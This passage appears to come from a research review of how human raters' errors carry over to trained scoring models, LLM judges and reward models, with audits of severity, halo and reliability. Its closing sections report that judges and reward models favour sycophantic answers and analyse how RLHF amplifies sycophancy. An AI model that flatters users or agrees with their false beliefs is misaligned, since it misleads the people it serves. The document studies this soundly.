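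The trained model was much closer to the humans, as expected if models inherit their raters' errors, but in task II it was 0.71 logits stricter than the human average. An answer with an even chance of credit from an average human would have a 33% chance from the model. One possible cause is that the model outputs the likelier score instead of an average. Another is that the human raters settled disagreements by agreeing on a consensus score. If they tended to refuse credit in doubtful cases, the consensus would be stricter than the average of their separate scores, and a model trained on it would inherit that severity even if no single rater was that strict. The study does not report the breakdown of consensus scores needed to test this.

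The humans' severity also varied more from video to video in task II than the trained model's did. Averaging could make the model's severity steadier, but GPT-4's was also fairly steady, and it wasn't trained on the humans' scores.

### Narrow score ranges

Trained models often use less of the scale than the raters they learned from. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which lessons were scored from 1 to 7 for the quality of the teacher's feedback. The human scores covered the whole scale and had a standard deviation of 1.14. Eight smaller language models fine-tuned for the task had standard deviations between 0.11 and 0.47, and none gave a 1 or a 7. The model with the narrowest spread averaged 4.01, so it gave almost every lesson a 4.

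If the raters had caused this centrality, their own scores should have bunched in the middle too. Uncertain prediction is a better explanation.

An exam body's account of its own system shows a milder version. *Operational Validation Evidence for the LANGUAGECERT Automated Writing Scoring System* (Coniam, Lampropoulou and Megaritis, 2025) compares scores from a model that LanguageCert trained on scored exam scripts with the final human scores for 2,394 test takers. The model and the humans were almost equally severe (0.01 and −0.01 logits), but the model's total scores varied less, with a standard deviation of 5.4 against 6.2 for the humans. On the first task, the model's highest score was 28 out of 32, while the humans' highest was 32.

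About 1.5% of the model's scores differed enough from the human score to require a review, compared with about 10% when two human examiners mark the same script. Coniam and colleagues caution that the two figures are not directly comparable, because the human scores had already been moderated. Their analysis also treats all the examiners as a single marker. The model's severity matched the examiners' combined severity, which is consistent with a model that inherited their average standard. However, the report does not estimate any individual examiner's severity, so it cannot show whether the model inherited that too.

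### When a rater supplies half of the reference score

A study of the French certification exam TCF shows how much such comparisons depend on the human score that researchers treat as correct. In *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (2026) trained eight kinds of model on 27,683 essays with two raters each. They tested the models on held-out essays from that corpus and on a separate set of 961 essays, each scored by nine to 55 raters. A single rater typically contributes half of the reference score in the first corpus, but at most about a tenth in the second.

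| Agreement with the reference score | Two raters per essay | Nine to 55 raters per essay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best model, QWK | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Individual human, QWK | 0.91 | 0.88 to 0.89 |
| Best model, same level | 60% | 67% |
| Individual human, same level | 75% | 59% to 65% |

The humans beat the model in the first corpus because they were partly being compared with themselves. With a large panel of raters, the same model beat the humans. The two sets of essays also differ in their mix of proficiency levels, so the change in raters may not explain the whole shift.

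These results support the averaging argument. The models learned from scores in which one person's quirks counted for half, yet they came closer to a large panel's judgment than an individual rater did. They evidently avoided many of these quirks. They could still have inherited errors shared by the whole panel, which this comparison would not reveal.

The study's fairness checks found no bias by gender, language or task in the large-panel essays. But the checks compared machine scores with human scores, so they would have missed any bias the model shared with its raters.

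Wilkens and colleagues also found that raters had agreed with one another 78% of the time on essays that the four leading models all placed at the right level, and 63% of the time on essays that all four got wrong. The models' tendency to fail where raters disagreed is poor evidence that they inherited the raters' errors, because an essay on the border between two levels is hard for anyone to place. Some of the worst failures clearly did not come from the raters. Human raters placed one kind of essay at the intermediate level B1 for its fluency and syntax, while the model put it at the beginner level A1 because of its many misspellings.

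### Other differences between trained and prompted models

In Hardy's study, the encoders differ from ChatGPT in architecture and in the text they read, as well as in their training ratings. *Is ChatGPT a Good Teacher Coach?* gave ChatGPT selected passages with few transcription gaps and labelled speakers, which should have helped it. The encoders had the advantage of training on hundreds of similar lessons, so they may have learned both how classroom talk works and how these raters score it. Training the same encoder on the same lessons with a different panel's scores would give a closer comparison.

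The contrast is also mostly about agreement. Even if training on the ratings explains the whole gap between 0.46 and 0.04, much of what the encoders learned may be the raters' sound judgement, and we can't tell from the gap how much of the raters' error they also learned.

ChatGPT's age is probably not the main reason for its poor results. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, prompted 16 newer models to score lessons from the same dataset, and the models' scores still correlated more strongly with each other than with the expert raters' scores. They also compared the models' scores with how much each teacher's students learned. The choice of model and prompt reliably explained only 15% of the mismatch between the two, and Hardy and Kim attribute much of the rest to the models' shared pretraining.

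The newer models' scores on different items also rose and fell together more than the experts' scores did. This looks like halo, which none of Hardy's six tests measures, but the pattern appeared in models that nobody had trained on these raters' scores for the task. Finding it in the encoders would therefore be weak evidence of inheritance, particularly as each encoder predicts all 25 scores from the same internal layers.

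## Rater-effect audits of general-purpose language models

Many people use a language model as a judge without training it on scores. Researchers have begun to audit these judges by treating each model as another rater and estimating its severity, halo and other rater effects alongside those of a human panel.

As far as outsiders know, nobody trained these models on the ratings of the panels they are compared with. A model that is much harsher than a panel is not simply a copy of it, though it may have learned to be harsh from other people. Equal harshness doesn't prove that the model learned from the panel, because the rubric, the pretraining text or coincidence could also explain the match.

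### Severity in twelve judges

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, posted in August 2026, Veerendra Kumar Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the main data. Twelve models scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian national exam, on five criteria that add up to 1,000 points. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays from ASAP. Each model scored every essay three times and could return only scores, with no written reasoning. Because the models scored the same essays, the differences between their average scores directly show their relative severity.

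| Judge | Average difference from human scores | Correlation with human scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 32B | −55 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 |
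| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 |

The most lenient and most severe judges are 219 points apart, but their correlations with the human scores are similar (0.50 and 0.53), so correlation is not a reliable measure of severity. QWK is sensitive to severity but isn't a reliable measure of it either. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.5 have nearly the same QWK (0.38 and 0.36), although one is 87 points harsher than the other.

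Eleven of the twelve judges scored below the humans. The humans marked the essays for online practice platforms and may have been generous, so the gap may reflect their leniency as much as the judges' severity. A different human standard would shift all twelve judges by the same amount relative to the humans, so the 219-point spread between them would not change.

All eleven judges scored more harshly than ASAP's trained raters on all four essay topics. The harshest and most lenient judges differed by 15% to 33% of the score range, depending on the topic. Sunkavalli calculates that severity varied 8 to 15 times as much among the judges as between the two human raters. That probably overstates the contrast, since each of ASAP's two columns of human scores may combine scores from many people.

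Both sets of essays are public, so they could have been in the models' pretraining data. Sunkavalli gave eleven of the models the first 150 words of some essays and compared the models' continuations with the original text. None showed signs of memorisation, but Sunkavalli calls this a weak test, and it did not check whether the models had memorised the human scores.

### How severity changes with the exam and the rubric

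Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest of the judges on the Portuguese essays but the sixth harshest of eleven on the English ones. Llama 3.3 70B was slightly lenient in Portuguese, but in English its scores averaged 19% of the score range below the human scores.

Severity also changed with the scoring format, even on the same essays. Sunkavalli had eleven models give some of the Portuguese essays a single overall score instead of five separate ones. Some models became harsher and others more lenient, by as much as 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores, or about 140 points.

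Rewording the rubric changed the order of the judges less in Portuguese than in English. The published rank correlations imply that it reversed 3 of the 55 pairs of judges in Portuguese and 12 in English. One likely reason is that nine of the eleven judges differed from one another by at most 7% of the score range on the English topic, so a small change could reorder them.

Sunkavalli also looked for centrality. On the Portuguese essays, the judges gave the weakest fifth an average of 62 points more than the humans did, and the strongest fifth 216 points less. But sorting essays by an unreliable human score exaggerates this pattern, because some scores are extreme by chance.

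The English essays allowed a fairer test because Sunkavalli could sort them by one human's scores and compare the judges with the other human. The judges compressed the scale on two of the four topics, did not compress it on the third, and stretched it on the fourth, so these models did not show centrality consistently.

### How much of the variance comes from the judges

The repeated scores let Sunkavalli's G study of the Portuguese essays separate idiosyncrasy from error.

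| Source of variance | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Essays on the same topic | 56.7% |
| Topics | 3.5% |
| Judges' severity | 16.7% |
| Judge × topic | 1.0% |
| Judge × essay (idiosyncrasy) | 14.3% |
| Repeated scores | 7.8% |

Putting these components into the D-study formulas, with differences between essays and topics as the quality to be measured, gives the following coefficients.

| Design | Generalizability (ranking) | Dependability (actual scores) |
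| --- | --- | --- |
| One judge, one score | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| One judge, average of three scores | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Three judges, one score each | 0.89 | 0.82 |

Using three different judges improves reliability much more than taking three scores from the same judge. But these coefficients only predict agreement with other language models of this kind. The judges' scores correlated with the human scores at around 0.5, which suggests that the human scores were unreliable, that the judges share preferences the human raters don't have, or both. The 56.7% includes any error common to all twelve judges.

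Much of the variation between repeated scores came from the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Setting it to zero removed between 38% and 100% of that variation, depending on the judge, but changed average severity by no more than 9 points, so a judge's severity doesn't come from random sampling. On three of the four English topics, even the best judge's average of three scores was further from the human scores than the two human raters' scores were from each other.

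### New versions and two failed predictions

Sunkavalli compared five models with their successors on the Portuguese essays.

| Change of version | Change in average score |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain. The essays, rubric and human scores were the same each time, so the models or the way the hosting platform ran them must have caused the changes. A judge that happens to match a panel's severity may stop matching it after the next release. Developers have released newer models since this audit, and these figures can't be carried over to them.

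Two of the preregistered predictions failed. The first was that correcting for severity would change which judges agree best with humans. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's severity on half of the essays, subtracted it from the judge's scores on the other half and ranked the judges by QWK again. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest swap amounted to only 0.029, and chance could produce swaps of up to about 0.107. The test could have detected only large effects because the twelve judges' QWKs lie within 0.20 of each other. Severity might still determine the order of closely matched judges.

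The second failed prediction was "silent drift", in which a new version becomes harsher or more lenient while its agreement with humans stays the same. Agreement, measured by QWK, clearly changed in four of the five comparisons. It fell by about 0.11 from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 and rose by about 0.15 from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite. A developer who tracked QWK would have noticed a change, but could not have told from QWK whether the judge had become harsher.

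### A halo result that reversed

Sunkavalli also used residual correlations to test whether the judges show more halo than trained raters. On the Portuguese essays, the judges' correlations averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. The Portuguese data don't identify individual raters, so the human baseline came from the trained raters of two English topics. Their correlations were 0.00 to 0.07 on one topic and 0.26 on the other, which gave a pooled baseline of 0.15. The judges exceeded it by 0.116, just over the preregistered margin of 0.10.

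This comparison mixed two languages and two sets of criteria. After an independent review raised the problem, Sunkavalli had the models score the two English topics on the same traits the humans had scored, and analysed all the raters together for each topic.

| | Judges, range | Judges, median | The two human raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First topic | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
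| Second topic | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The humans now showed more halo than most of the judges. The humans' halo values had risen sharply. These values are residual correlations, which can rise when other raters are added to the analysis.

This may make the second comparison unfair to the humans. If the eleven judges share a general impression of an essay, the analysis largely treats that impression as the essay's quality, and a human rater with a different general impression appears to show a halo effect.

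Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved. Sunkavalli also discloses that the second check was run only after the first result was known, and might not have been run if the prediction had clearly failed.

### Nine models on a human hate-speech scale

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, placed nine models on a scale built from 11,143 people's ratings of social media comments. The raters answered ten questions about each comment, ranging from whether it was respectful to whether it called for mass killing. An MFRM fitted to their answers gives each comment a hatefulness score and each question a difficulty. Sachdeva and Boudol kept those values fixed and estimated each model's severity on the same scale.

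Severe raters here are those who seldom call a comment hateful. All nine models were less severe than the median human, so they flagged comments more readily. Their severity estimates ran from −0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. Where GPT-5.4 is equally likely to choose either of two neighbouring answers, Llama would choose the one that rates the comment as more hateful 75% of the time. The other seven models were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B.

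In a larger group of 33 models, those that scored higher on a general capability index tended to flag less (a correlation of 0.52). If that trend has continued, their successors may be closer to the median human.

The models flagged more on only some questions. Compared with their own overall severity, all nine applied the general label "hate speech" more readily, but most were more reluctant to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. For example, 65% of the human raters but only two of the nine models rated a comment telling an immigrant to learn the language as dehumanising. Sachdeva and Boudol think the models interpret the most serious questions more literally. They suspect that safety training taught the models to label any negative remark near a mention of a targeted group as hate speech. If that training used human ratings, the models could have inherited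 this tendency from people outside this panel.

Most models also flagged less when the questions ran from genocide to general sentiment instead of the other way round. The change was statistically significant only for the four least capable models: Grok 4.1, MiniMax M2.5, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.3 70B. For GPT-OSS 120B, this order would lower a 50% chance of the more hateful answer to 35%.

Sachdeva and Boudol also tested whether severity depended on the group a comment was about, using 5,990 comments. Of 126 combinations of model and group, 82 showed a significant difference. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their overall severity predicted, and they generally flagged comments about gay people less readily. For comments about Black people, the more capable models generally flagged less readily than predicted and the less capable ones more readily. All these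 tests use the human scale as the standard, so if the human raters as a group flagged too few anti-Muslim comments, a fair model would look oversensitive to those comments.

### Disordered thresholds

The thresholds between answers should rise along the scale, so that "strongly agree" requires a more hateful comment than "agree". Suppose instead that a three-point question has thresholds of +1 and −1, in that order, and that subtracting the question's difficulty and the rater's severity from a comment's hatefulness gives zero. The three answers then have probabilities of 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. The middle answer is never the most likely one, however hateful the comment, so it adds little to the measurement.

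Sachdeva and Boudol found badly disordered thresholds in the models' answers on dehumanisation, violence and genocide. The models still agreed well with each other on violence (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76), so an ordinary agreement check would not have revealed the problem.

Like the models' answers, the human answers on genocide in the hate-speech data had faulty thresholds, so the five options were merged into two. But the question itself could explain the fault in both groups, because it is unclear what it would mean to agree only mildly that a comment calls for mass killing. The resemblance is therefore poor evidence that the models inherited the problem.

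### Which summaries are hard to judge

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compares where people and models give erratic ratings. It uses 1,600 machine-written news summaries that three experts and five crowd workers had rated for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. Seventeen models with downloadable weights and up to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Phi, Llama, Gemma, Ministral and OpenChat families, rated the same summaries.

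One many-facet Rasch model (MFRM) was fitted to the human ratings and another to the models' ratings. Residual hardness is the average absolute residual for each summary and criterion. If the MFRM expects a 4 from each of three raters and they give 4, 2 and 5, the absolute residuals are 0, 2 and 1, so the residual hardness is 1.

| Groups compared | Rank correlation of quality | Rank correlation of hardness |
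| --- | --- | --- |
| All humans and all models | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| All humans and the seven largest models | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Experts and the seven largest models | 0.69 | 0.09 |

The models partly agreed with people about which summaries were good, but barely agreed about which were hard to rate. They had the most trouble with consistency, where 75% of the summaries were hard for the models and 51% for the humans. On coherence, 35% were hard for the models and 57% for the humans. Cong and colleagues suggest that checking a summary's claims against the source is difficult for models, whereas people may apply varying standards of coherence.

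These results provide little evidence about inheritance, because there is no particular reason to expect a judge that had learned the panel's average scores to be erratic where the panel was divided. Hardness is also an average of only a few noisy residuals, which lowers its correlations. The quality column is more useful. Dropping the crowd workers raised the correlation from 0.41 to 0.69, so the same seven models look mediocre or fairly good depending on which people they are compared with.

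### Ten models on a Chinese exam

In *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, Jiao, Song and Lee (2025) had ten models and two certified human raters, R1 and R2, score 120 essays by 30 American college students of Chinese. The students answered tasks from past Advanced Placement (AP) Chinese exams. Each essay got an overall score and three trait scores. A higher number in the table means a harsher rater.

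| Severity in logits | Overall scores | Trait scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human R2 | −0.81 | −0.55 |
| Human R1 | −0.20 | −0.47 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | −0.37 | −0.31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.30 | −0.17 |
| DeepSeek R1 | −0.18 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.14 | −0.29 |
| DeepSeek V3 | −0.10 | 0.05 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 0.02 | −0.10 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
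| Gemini 2.0 | 1.25 | 0.76 |

All ten models are now several generations old. In the published version of the study, *Evaluating Rater Effects of Large Language Models in Automated Essay Scoring*, Jiao, Song and Lee (2026) warn that the sample is too small to rank models.

Both humans had fit values of about 0.6 on the overall scores, which Jiao and colleagues read as possible centrality. The two humans may instead have been more consistent than the ten models. In a basic MFRM, consistent raters look too predictable when most of the others are erratic.

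A G study by the same researchers supports that explanation. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) analysed scores from the two humans and seven of the models on two kinds of task, telling a story from pictures and answering an email. The table gives the variance components that involve the raters.

| Source of variance | Story: humans | Story: models | Email: humans | Email: models |
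| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severity across tasks | 0.091 | 0.036 | 0.096 | 0.000 |
| Severity on particular tasks | 0.000 | 0.070 | 0.004 | 0.188 |
| Liking for particular students' work | 0.059 | 0.094 | 0.054 | 0.021 |
| Liking for particular essays, and error | 0.068 | 0.311 | 0.088 | 0.396 |

On any one task, the models differed in severity at least as much as the two humans did. Adding the first two rows gives the variance in severity on one task, which on stories is 0.106 for the models and 0.091 for the humans, and on emails is 0.188 for the models and 0.100 for the humans. The top row alone seems to conflict with Sunkavalli's audit, since the models differed less than the humans there, but the harshest model on one task was often not the harshest on the next. With only two humans and seven models, all these estimates are rough.

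The contrast is larger in the bottom row, where the models disagreed about individual essays more than four times as much as the humans did. This made the models' scores less reliable. With two raters and two tasks of each kind, the generalizability coefficient was 0.81 for humans and 0.71 for models. Email scores were more reliable when a human was paired with one model than with two, because the second model reduced the human's share of the average from a half to a third.

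### Prompts, models and runs

The wording of the prompt is another facet, and Kishore shows how to include it in a D study. When q prompts, m models and r runs (repeated scores) are averaged, the error in ranking is:

error = (work × prompt)/q + (work × model)/m + (work × prompt × model)/(qm) + run/(qmr)

In Kishore's simulated data, the four components are 0.052, 0.154, 0.072 and 0.108, and the work component is 1.089. Four scores per text from one model, each with a different prompt, have an error of 0.212 and a coefficient of 1.089/(1.089 + 0.212) = 0.84. Two prompts with each of two models also produce four scores per text, but they reduce the error to 0.148 and raise the coefficient to 0.88. Five runs of one model with one prompt have a coefficient of only 0.78.

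Kishore chose these values as an illustration, but studies of real models suggest the same pattern. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that one or two factors, most often the choice of judge, usually accounted for most of the variance, while temperature and additional runs mattered much less. Hardy and Kim tested three kinds of prompt on classroom transcripts and found that prompts accounted for little of the variance compared with other sources.

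An effect that is small on average can be large for a particular model. When Sachdeva and Boudol asked their ten questions one at a time instead of all together, most of the models' severities changed by less than 0.2 logits, but MiniMax M2.5's changed by 0.63.

### When a model matches the expert

*Judging the Judges*, a paper for the 2026 meeting of the American Educational Research Association, reports that a language model matched a human expert's overall severity on an English language arts test. *Comparing English Essay Scoring*, from the same meeting, reports significant differences between human raters and two models, ChatGPT-4o and Gemma 3 12B, on 1,244 essays by English learners.

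The choice of human rater could explain a match like the first one. In the Chinese exam study, six of the ten models were within 0.25 logits of R1's severity on the overall scores, but none was within 0.4 logits of R2's. Any of those six would have seemed to match a human if compared only with R1, but would have looked harsh next to R2. The scoring method also matters, because all ten models were harsher than both humans on the trait scores.

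Matching overall severity can also hide errors that cancel out. The model in *Judging the Judges* was relatively lenient on the development of ideas and harsher on language conventions. DeepSeek V3 had a similar pattern on the Chinese essays, with a severity of −0.30 for completing the task and 0.54 for language use. ChatGPT 3.5 had the opposite pattern, with severities of −0.13 and −0.55, so not all language models share this bias.

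Nobody has rerun these audits with the same models, prompts and human raters, so how much each of these causes contributes to the disagreement is unknown. Sunkavalli's test with a single overall score does show that the form of the rubric can change a judge's severity substantially, even when the essays and human standard stay the same.

### Examples scored by one of the raters

In the Chinese exam study, the models could have inherited rater errors from R1, who prepared their instructions and supplied scored sample essays. Some of the samples came from the exam board's website, and human raters had scored the others earlier. If the models had picked up R1's standards from this material, they should agree with R1 more than with R2.

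On the overall scores, the models' QWK was higher with R1 than with R2 in 32 of the 40 comparisons (ten models on four tasks). But R1 was the harsher of the two human raters, and most of the models were harsher still. QWK penalises differences in severity, so the models would tend to agree better with R1 even if they had learned nothing from the examples.

The scores for completing the task help separate these explanations, because R1 was slightly more lenient than R2 on that trait. The models' QWK was higher with R1 in only 17 of the 40 comparisons, higher with R2 in 22 and equal in one. The models therefore no longer tended to agree more closely with R1 when R1 was not the harsher rater, which suggests that most of the closer agreement on other traits came from similar severity and not from R1's examples. The evidence is weak because each comparison uses only 30 essays and all of them involve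 the same two raters. Researchers could test this directly by giving the same models a second set of examples, scored by R2, and checking whether the models' scores moved towards R2's.

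## Reward models and the people who supply the preferences

Reward models are more closely linked to human raters than prompted language models are, because developers train them directly on people's choices between two replies. A rater's overall severity doesn't affect which reply they choose, so the errors a reward model can inherit come mainly from what its raters like and how consistently they choose.

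### The Bradley–Terry model

A reward model gives each reply a number, called its reward. The Bradley–Terry model turns two rewards into the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.50, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88.

Liu and colleagues describe the usual way to build a reward model. A developer takes a pretrained language model, replaces its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjusts the whole network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. If the model assigned A a probability of 0.73, the loss is 0.31 when the person chose A and 1.31 when the person chose B. If 75 of 100 people choose A, the total loss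 is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by ln(75/25), or 1.10.

The formula has no term for the individual annotator. As Liu and colleagues point out, it assumes that all annotators choose by the same rewards and equally reliably.

### Pooling raters who differ

A multiplier on the reward difference can represent how consistent an annotator is. Suppose reply A leads by 1. A careful rater with a multiplier of 2 chooses A with probability 0.88, while someone who clicks at random has a multiplier of 0 and chooses A half the time. If each supplies half of the labels, A wins 69% of the comparisons and the fitted lead is 0.80, compared with 2 from the careful rater's labels alone. Random clicking shrinks the differences between rewards but doesn't reverse them. The shrinkage can vary by topic, because an annotator may be much more reliable on some prompts than on others.

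Raters can also rank replies differently because their tastes differ. Suppose 60% of raters like long replies and choose the longer one with probability 0.90, while the other 40% choose it with probability 0.20. The longer reply then wins 62% of the time and gets a lead of 0.49, which describes neither group. The lead would be the same if every rater had a mild preference for length and chose the longer reply with probability 0.62. A developer can't tell these two pools apart without knowing who made which choice.

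Some reward models predict a spread as well as an average reward for each reply. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that preferences between replies can't determine both, because different combinations of average and spread can give identical choice probabilities. Suppose rewards are normally distributed and one reply's average reward is 1 higher than the other's. If the difference between their rewards has a standard deviation of 2, the probability of choosing the reply with the higher average is 0.69. The probability is the same if the averages differ by 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1. The paper's method therefore also collects labels on whether each reply meets two fixed quality thresholds.

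Inconsistent ratings may also bias a reward model. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, checked how often people contradicted themselves in two datasets. In PRISM, where people score chatbot replies out of 100, the same person's scores for near-identical material differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 29% of ratings of prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 15 points.

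The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this difference in ratings could arise because a rater who puts nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Whatever the cause, including inconsistent raters shifts the verdict as well as making it noisier. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing them would improve a reward model.

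### Pairs that differ in one feature

Long replies may be more accurate, so a reward model's scores for ordinary replies don't show whether it rewards length or accuracy. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built pairs of answers meant to differ in a single feature: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) or vagueness.

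A language model rewrote an answer to strengthen one feature, for example by turning prose into a list, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other so that any side effects of machine rewriting would appear in both. They made 100 pairs per feature, collected three human judgements on each pair, and took the majority as the human preference. They tested four reward models built on Gemma and Llama, and three prompted judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

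The reward models preferred the structured answer 89.5% of the time and the verbose one 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, they opposed the human majority in 39.4% of cases. A judge choosing at random would oppose it in 50%, and the reward models exceeded that rate on jargon and vagueness.

Some of the disagreement between an AI judge and human raters comes from noise in the human verdicts. If each person picks the more popular answer with probability 0.7, a majority of three will still pick the less popular one 22% of the time, so even a judge that always picked the more popular answer would seem wrong that often.

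The sycophancy results show why overall rates aren't enough. The reward models chose the sycophantic answer about as often as people did, but they disagreed with the majority on about 41% of the pairs. The prompted judges chose the sycophantic answer more often, about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

### Inheritance and amplification

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 examples from Skywork, the preference dataset used to train all four reward models. The labels favoured the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained jargon. A reward model could have inherited both preferences from these labels, and could also have amplified them by relying on structure or jargon more than its raters did.

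The 65.5% in the labels and the 89.5% in the models measure different things, so the rise does not by itself show that the models amplified the raters' preference for structure. The training answers differed in many ways besides structure. The 89.5% also counts how often the structured answer got the higher reward, however small its lead. A 65.5% preference corresponds to a lead of 0.64. A reward model that had learned exactly this lead would give the structured answer the higher reward in 100% of pairs that differed only in structure, without amplifying the raters' preference.

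The human verdicts on the same pairs are a better comparison, because taking the majority of three also makes a mild preference look stronger. People chose the structured answers about as often as the reward models did, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of these pairs. This is consistent with the reward models inheriting people's preference for structure and amplifying it only a little.

Jargon is a better candidate for amplification, because the labels favoured it only slightly but the reward models chose it far more often than the human majority did. Across all five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that the models exaggerate subtle patterns in their training data.

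However, the raters may not have liked jargon. If answers with jargon in the training data also tended to be more accurate, raters who cared only about accuracy would have chosen them more often. The reward model would then have introduced the error itself, by rewarding jargon even in inaccurate answers.

Some of the supposedly human choices came from GPT-4. *Skywork-Reward* (2024), which introduced the collection, lists people as the labellers of 7,221 pairs from one source and 6,709 from another, and GPT-4 as the labeller of 8,504 pairs from a third. Part of the preference for structure could therefore come from GPT-4 rather than from people.

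Bharadwaj and colleagues also fine-tuned the reward models on new pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature always lost. The models' rate of conflict with the human majority fell by 17.1 percentage points for jargon and 22.8 for vagueness. Training pairs can therefore change these preferences, but this doesn't prove that the original pairs created them.

The underlying language model is another possible source of bias. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same preference data with the same settings. For a prompt requesting the greatest thing ever in one word, the Llama version ranked words about achievement and freedom higher than the Gemma version did, and words about love and relationships lower. The original language models already differed in the same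 way.

When Christian and colleagues used the Skywork data, the gap narrowed early in training but stopped closing about a third of the way through. With another dataset, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to close most of the gap. The study covered words related to values, not writing style, so it doesn't explain the preference for jargon. It does show that two reward models can learn from the same raters and still disagree systematically.

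Newer reward models learn from far more data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes 26 million preference pairs that people and AI systems selected together. That much data may weaken the influence of the original language model, but the AI's part in the selection makes it harder to trace a preference back to human raters.

### When a bias towards agreement reaches the reward

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive when raters' liking for agreement becomes a bias in the reward. They consider a prompt that expresses a false belief, such as a claim that climate change is a hoax. Some replies agree with the user and others correct the error. Only comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one can teach the reward model to favour either group, so the raters' bias is defined on those pairs:

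bias = average of log(P(agreeing reply preferred) / P(correcting reply preferred))

Each reply counts toward the average in proportion to how often the original language model would produce it. When the Bradley–Terry model describes people's choices exactly, the agreeing replies get a higher average reward if and only if this bias is positive. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to fit any set of rewards.

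Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons and still produce a reward model that favours correction on average. Suppose they compare ten equally common agreeing replies with the same correction. Nine of the replies beat it 60% of the time, for log-odds of 0.41 each. The tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time, for log-odds of −4.60. The log-odds average −0.09, so the average reward is slightly higher for correction.

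Pooling raters with different tastes generally breaks the condition that Bradley–Terry fits exactly. Shapira and colleagues therefore prove a weaker version:

average reward lead of agreement ≥ bias − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

Here ε is the average error in the model's predicted choice probabilities, and all true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.1, the reward is guaranteed to favour agreement if the bias is above 0.22, which corresponds to raters preferring agreement about 56% of the time on every pair. If some choices are nearly unanimous, so that δ is 0.01, the bias has to exceed 2.02, which corresponds to a preference for agreement about 88% of the time. The reward may still favour agreement when the bias is smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

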